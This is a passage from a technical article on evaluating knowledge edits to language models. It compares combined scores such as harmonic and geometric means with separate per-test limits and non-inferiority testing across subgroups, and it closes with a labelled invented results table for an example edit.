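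Evaluators also need more than one metric for each patient group. Many medical studies report the *AUROC*, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a healthy one. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) compares each group's AUROC with the overall figure, after rebalancing the test set so that differences in how common a disease is don't distort the comparison. But a hospital has to turn scores into decisions, usually with one threshold for everybody, and *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) locates the differences between groups at that threshold. Suppose an edit lowers every woman's score by the same small amount. The women's AUROC stays the same because their ranking doesn't change, but more women who are ill fall below the threshold. To catch this, an evaluator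 has to count missed diagnoses and false alarms in each group before and after the edit, using the hospital's actual threshold.

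## Combining the scores and deciding whether to accept an edit

These tests may produce a dozen scores for one edited model. Researchers comparing many editing methods usually combine the main scores into one. Someone deciding whether to release an edited model can instead set a limit for each score and require the edit to meet every limit.

### Harmonic and geometric means

Meng and colleagues rank editors on CounterFact by their *editing score*, the harmonic mean of success on edit prompts, paraphrases and neighbours. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (2025) uses the same score. *HoReN* uses the geometric mean of reliability, generalization and locality, under the name *overall performance*. For three scores $a$, $b$ and $c$:

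$$\text{geometric mean} = (abc)^{1/3}, \qquad \text{harmonic mean} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{a}+\frac{1}{b}+\frac{1}{c}}$$

Suppose an editor scores 1.00, 0.90 and 0.50. The arithmetic mean is 2.40/3 = 0.80, the geometric mean is the cube root of 0.45, or 0.77, and the harmonic mean is 3/(1 + 1.11 + 2) = 0.73. The geometric and harmonic means are lower because they give more weight to the lowest score. A small improvement in the 0.50 raises the geometric mean twice as much as the same improvement in the 1.00 would, and the harmonic mean four times as much.

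Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Moir*, chose the harmonic mean because a model that has lost one core ability is not "mostly preserved". They calculate one score for the edits and another for six general benchmarks. In one of their tests, 2,000 MEMIT edits to OLMo-2-7B-Instruct cut its coding accuracy from 39.0% to 14.0% and its school arithmetic accuracy from 77.3% to 35.2%, with much smaller losses on the other four benchmarks. When accuracy after editing is divided by accuracy before editing for each benchmark, the six ratios have an arithmetic mean of 0.74 and a harmonic mean of 0.64. The harmonic mean gives a better warning of the damage, but 0.64 alone doesn't show that the model lost nearly two thirds of its coding accuracy.

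### Equal scores for different editors

The table gives the three means for some of *HoReN*'s results on Llama-3.1-8B with zsRE edits:

| Editor | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WISE, 500 edits | 0.71 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| UltraEdit, 500 edits | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| GRACE, 1,000 edits | 0.99 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.14 |

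WISE and UltraEdit are practically tied on all three means. WISE leaves unrelated answers unchanged but gets more than a quarter of the target tokens wrong, while UltraEdit makes most of its edits but changes 39% of the tokens in unrelated answers. A hospital would probably prefer WISE, because a failed edit leaves an error the hospital already knows about. The choice of mean can matter a lot when one score is close to zero, as it is for GRACE.

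A combined score also has the weaknesses of its components. Meng and colleagues made 10,000 edits to GPT-J with plain fine-tuning and measured an editing score of 67.6, although the edited model could no longer write normal text. They measured text quality separately, and the editing score doesn't include it. The model edited with ROME was also broken and scored 50.3, while the unedited model scored 22.4 because it rightly preferred the true answers to the false targets.

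The highest achievable score also depends on the test set. On zsRE, the unedited GPT-J answers only 27% of the unrelated questions correctly, so an editor that made every edit perfectly and changed nothing else would have a harmonic mean of 53. MEMIT's score of 51 is close to that maximum, though it looks far worse than its 85.8 on CounterFact.

Changing the locality measure can reverse a ranking. In an invented example, one editor succeeds on 95% of edits and another on 80%, and both have a rival-answer score of 85%. The harmonic means are 0.90 and 0.82, so the first editor ranks higher. However, the most probable next token stays the same on 50% of prompts for the first editor and 80% for the second. With that as the locality measure, the harmonic means are 0.66 and 0.80, so the second editor ranks higher.

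None of these combined scores has a subgroup term. An evaluator could add one, such as the lowest accuracy ratio of any group, but high scores on the other terms could still offset a low ratio. An editor with three scores of 0.90 and a worst-group ratio of 0.60 has a harmonic mean of 0.80. So does an editor with three perfect scores and a worst-group ratio of 0.50.

### Separate limits

Setting a separate limit for each test prevents a better score on one from compensating for a failure on another. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) proposes such a rule for updates to medical software. An update is acceptable if it improves at least one measure and worsens none of the others by more than a preset margin. The measures can include accuracy in particular subgroups. For a model edit, the improvement would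 normally be the corrected answer, and the margins would apply to everything else.

Medical regulation already lets manufacturers agree on changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued final guidance on this for AI-enabled devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A manufacturer with a predetermined change control plan can make the changes it covers without a new marketing application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

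A limit should be based on the smallest loss that would matter to users. Lakens (2017) recommends setting bounds this way in *Equivalence Tests*. If a service answers 10,000 questions a month in Spanish, a loss of 3 percentage points means 300 more wrong answers a month. The operator can decide whether that is tolerable before anyone sees the results. Once the results are known, it is too easy to pick a limit that the edit happens to meet.

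The evaluator then has to check that the test set is large enough for the limit. The sample-size formula $n \approx 6.2\,q/\delta^2$ also applies here, with the limit in place of $\delta$, as long as the edit truly has no net effect on the group. With 10% of answers flipping and a limit of 3 points, that is about 690 questions for each group. Testing more groups requires more questions per group, because the edit has to pass in all of them. If a harmless edit has an 80% chance of passing in each of 20 independent groups, it has only about a 1% chance of passing in every one. To restore the overall chance to roughly 80%, each group needs about 2.5 times as many questions.

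### Why a non-significant loss is not enough

A rule that accepts an edit unless some group shows a statistically significant loss is easier to pass with less data. A loss may fail to reach significance because it is small or because there were too few questions to detect it. As Halsey (2025) points out in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, a p-value can count against the hypothesis of no effect but not in favour of it.

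A *non-inferiority test* reverses the burden of proof by starting from the assumption that the new model is worse by more than the limit. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) recommends this kind of test when a new model has advantages that the performance measure doesn't capture, which is true of most edits. With $\hat{D}$ for the measured change in accuracy, $\text{SE}$ for its standard error and $\varepsilon$ for the limit, the two rules at the 5% level are:

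$$\text{no detected harm: } \hat{D} + 1.645\,\text{SE} \ge -\varepsilon, \qquad \text{non-inferiority: } \hat{D} - 1.645\,\text{SE} \ge -\varepsilon$$

Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, calculate how much the sign matters. Suppose the true drop in accuracy from an update is 20 points, the largest acceptable drop is 5 points and the standard error is 10 points. The no-detected-harm rule accepts the update 56% of the time, while the non-inferiority rule accepts it less than 0.1% of the time.

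They also simulated an update that was slightly over the limit in one of 32 groups, losing 2.2 points when 2 were permitted. The no-detected-harm rule accepted it in 99.7% of trials and the non-inferiority rule in 2.6%. Accepting this update would do little damage because the loss was so close to the limit, but the simulation also shows a problem with correcting for many groups. The no-detected-harm rule used a Bonferroni correction, which made harm harder to detect as the number of groups grew. A non-inferiority rule needs no such correction if every group has to pass, because a harmful edit must still pass the test in the group it harms.

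### Choosing and judging on different questions

Developers often try several layers or edit strengths and keep the best. If they evaluate the winner on the same questions they used to choose it, its score will be too high. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, measured this effect on ordinary prediction models. When a developer accepted every update that improved the validation score, 12.5% to 25.6% of the accepted updates brought no improvement on new data. Among accepted updates with a validation gain of half a point or less, 38% to 64% brought no improvement.

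Sunaryono's remedy is to choose the update on one part of the data, test it on another, and accept it only if the lower end of the interval for its gain exceeds a preset margin. Under this rule, at most 1.7% of the accepted updates were false improvements. For model edits, the simplest version is to reserve a set of questions for the final test.

Small permitted losses can also add up. Twenty edits that each lower a group's score by 1 point could lower it by 20 points in total, even if every edit met its limit. Feng and colleagues call this gradual decline *bio-creep*, and it occurred regularly in their simulations of simple approval rules. A developer who makes many edits should therefore also compare the latest model with the original and set a limit on the total loss.

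### Groups too small to judge

Zhang and colleagues keep the old model whenever the data are insufficient. In their test with a small classifier of handwritten digits, they kept it every time. The test had only 35 to 37 images per class and allowed accuracy to drop by at most 3 points. With so few images, their formula, which makes very few assumptions about the data, subtracts about 41 points from the measured change. A class would therefore have had to improve by about 38 points to pass, which was impossible because the model was already 95% accurate. A paired test that accounts for how few answers flip would need less data, but 36 images would still be very few.

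*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) instead applies its requirement only to subgroups above a minimum share of the data. This makes the audit feasible but leaves the smallest groups unprotected. Loosening the limit for small groups has the same drawback.

Ideally, the evaluator collects or writes more questions for the group. If that is impossible, they can read every changed answer and report the group as unresolved. Whether an unresolved group blocks the edit should depend on how much harm the old error could do, because rejecting the edit leaves that error in place. Correcting a wrong drug dose may justify some uncertainty about the edit's side effects, but correcting the name of a photographer's spouse can wait.

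### Ranking methods and releasing a model

Setting a separate limit for each score would make research results hard to compare, because laboratories would choose different limits. Two methods that both passed could not be ranked, and an edit that missed one limit by a tenth of a point would fail however good it was otherwise. A single score avoids these problems and makes trends easy to see, such as AlphaEdit's drop in overall performance from 0.82 to 0.10 between 2,000 and 5,000 edits in *HoReN*'s tests. Developers can also optimize a single score when they adjust a method's settings.

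These advantages matter much less when deciding whether to accept one edit. The developer doesn't need to know how the editing method ranks against nine others, and a high average doesn't help users whose answers got worse. Developers can also combine the two approaches, first using limits to rule out unacceptable edits and then ranking the rest by a combined score. Researchers can help by publishing the component scores next to the combined one, as both Meng and colleagues and *HoReN* do.

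### A filled-in results table

The figures below are invented. They describe the Grete Stern edit in a model that answers questions in English, Spanish and German. The evaluator set the limits beforehand and used questions that were not used to choose the edit. "Worst plausible" is the lower end of a one-sided 95% interval, and is omitted where the questions are a fixed checklist rather than a sample.

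| Test | Questions | Result | Worst plausible | Limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit prompt, free generation | 1 | correct | – | correct | met |
| Rephrasings | 100 | 97% correct | 93% | at least 90% | met |
| Consequences of the edit | 20 | 17 correct | – | at least 15 | met |
| Other facts about Stern | 80 | 2 negative flips | – | at most 3 | met |
| Other people's spouses | 1,000 | 94% unchanged | 93% | at least 90% | met |
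| General questions, all | 10,000 | 83.9% → 83.5% | −0.6 points | −1 point | met |
| General questions, English | 8,940 | 85.0% → 85.3% | +0.1 points | −3 points | met |
| General questions, Spanish | 1,000 | 75.0% → 69.0% | −7.6 points | −3 points | failed |
| General questions, German | 60 | 70.0% → 66.7% | −10.0 points | −3 points | unresolved |

The edit almost certainly exceeds the limit in Spanish, where the model lost 78 correct answers and gained 18. A one-sided interval puts the net loss at 4.4 points or more. The usual summary figures are excellent despite this loss. Reliability is 1.00, generalization is 0.97 and locality is 0.94, so their geometric and harmonic means are both 0.97, and the overall accuracy ratio is 0.996.

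German had 4 negative flips and 2 positive ones. A paired test gives *p* = 0.34, so a rule based only on significant harm would have passed this group. The data are consistent with anything from a 10-point loss to a 3-point gain, and at this flip rate the evaluator would need about 690 questions instead of 60.

The developer should reject the edit and keep the old model, then read the 78 lost Spanish answers and try a weaker edit or a method that leaves the weights unchanged. The final test of the next version should use new Spanish questions and several hundred more German ones. Until then, a lookup table can correct the answer to the exact question about Stern's husband, but it will miss most rephrasings.
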